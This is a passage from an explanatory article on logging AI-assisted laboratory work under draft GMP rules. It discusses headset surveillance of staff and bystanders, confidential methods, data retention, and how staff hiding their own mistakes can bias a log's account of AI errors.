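The draft also covers people acknowledging alarms, so dismissing a headset's warning would probably be logged. But its audit-trail clause, like the one in Part 11, concerns what users do, so a company could comply without recording what the AI advised. The draft of Annex 22 would partly fill this gap. According to Pharmaceutical Online, if a company relies on a person to review a model's output, it would have to keep records of that review.

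None of this is final. GMP Publishing lists the Annex 11 revision for the last quarter of 2026, but that date looks optimistic because, in another update, it reports that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and still had to review them in detail.

Most university laboratories aren't bound by any of these rules, but they can adopt the easiest parts. A shared spreadsheet with personal log-ins, a saved copy of the AI's answer, the lot number of each reagent and a photograph of the instrument's display would have been enough to solve the photoresist example.

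### Surveillance, bystanders and confidential methods

A detailed log of laboratory work also records the people doing it. The APEX headset can save video and hand and eye movements, and it maps the room and tracks the wearer's position. LabOS glasses stream what the wearer sees and hears. A manager could use such data to find out how long a technician spent away from the bench or how often they hesitated. People may reasonably refuse to wear a device that collects this data, even if they would welcome a warning about a wrong setting.

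Regulated laboratories can't solve this problem with anonymous logs because they need to know who did the work. It is more realistic to collect less data and restrict its use. The photoresist example needed no video, sound or eye tracking. The laboratory could replace names with codes in routine reviews, let only a few people look up the codes, and agree in writing that managers won't use the log to assess performance. Such an agreement depends on trust, since the employer usually controls the data.

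Bystanders have even more reason to object to being recorded, because they never agreed to wear a headset. It may record a colleague's face, a private conversation at the next bench or a patient's name on a sample. Turning off the microphone, blurring faces and showing a visible light during recording would help. Where people handle patient samples or discuss personal matters, the laboratory may have to rely on instrument readings instead of a camera.

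Sending headset video to an outside server can also expose confidential methods. The video shows the labels, the settings and the order of the steps, and an unpublished protocol may be patentable. Running APEX's models on the headset, as Lin and colleagues suggest, would avoid this, and LabOS can already stream to a server inside the laboratory, although models that fit on local hardware may be less capable. Local processing does not prevent surveillance, because an employer can search a local server even more easily than an outside one.

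Limited retention helps with all three problems. A laboratory could delete video once it has checked the result and keep only the short written entry. But deletion conflicts with the principle that records should be complete and enduring. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes a draft rule under which documentation must stay complete and readable throughout its life, whether it consists of text, images, video or audio. Under that rule, a medicine manufacturer that treats headset footage as its official record couldn't delete the footage early. It would do better to make the instrument readings the official record and use the camera only for guidance.

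### Why people hide mistakes

A log's value also depends on whether people cooperate. If a supervisor uses it to decide whom to reprimand, experimenters can take off the headset before a difficult step, ask a chatbot on their own phone, or enter the expected value instead of the one they measured.

When people hide their mistakes, the log becomes biased as well as incomplete. Suppose a laboratory has ten failures caused by typing mistakes and ten caused by wrong AI values. If people hide eight of their own mistakes and none of the AI's, the log will contain two typing mistakes and ten AI errors. The laboratory will conclude that the AI caused five-sixths of its failures, when it caused half. It may then buy a better model instead of the direct connection to the instrument that it needed to prevent typing mistakes.

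PIC/S advises companies to encourage staff to report their failures and mistakes freely, and to provide a confidential way to report breaches of policy. It warns that severe punishment may stop other staff from disclosing what they know, but it also says companies should deal promptly with deliberate falsification. A laboratory could promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake they report, while treating a false entry as misconduct. Staff will judge that promise by what happens to the first person who reports an expensive mistake.
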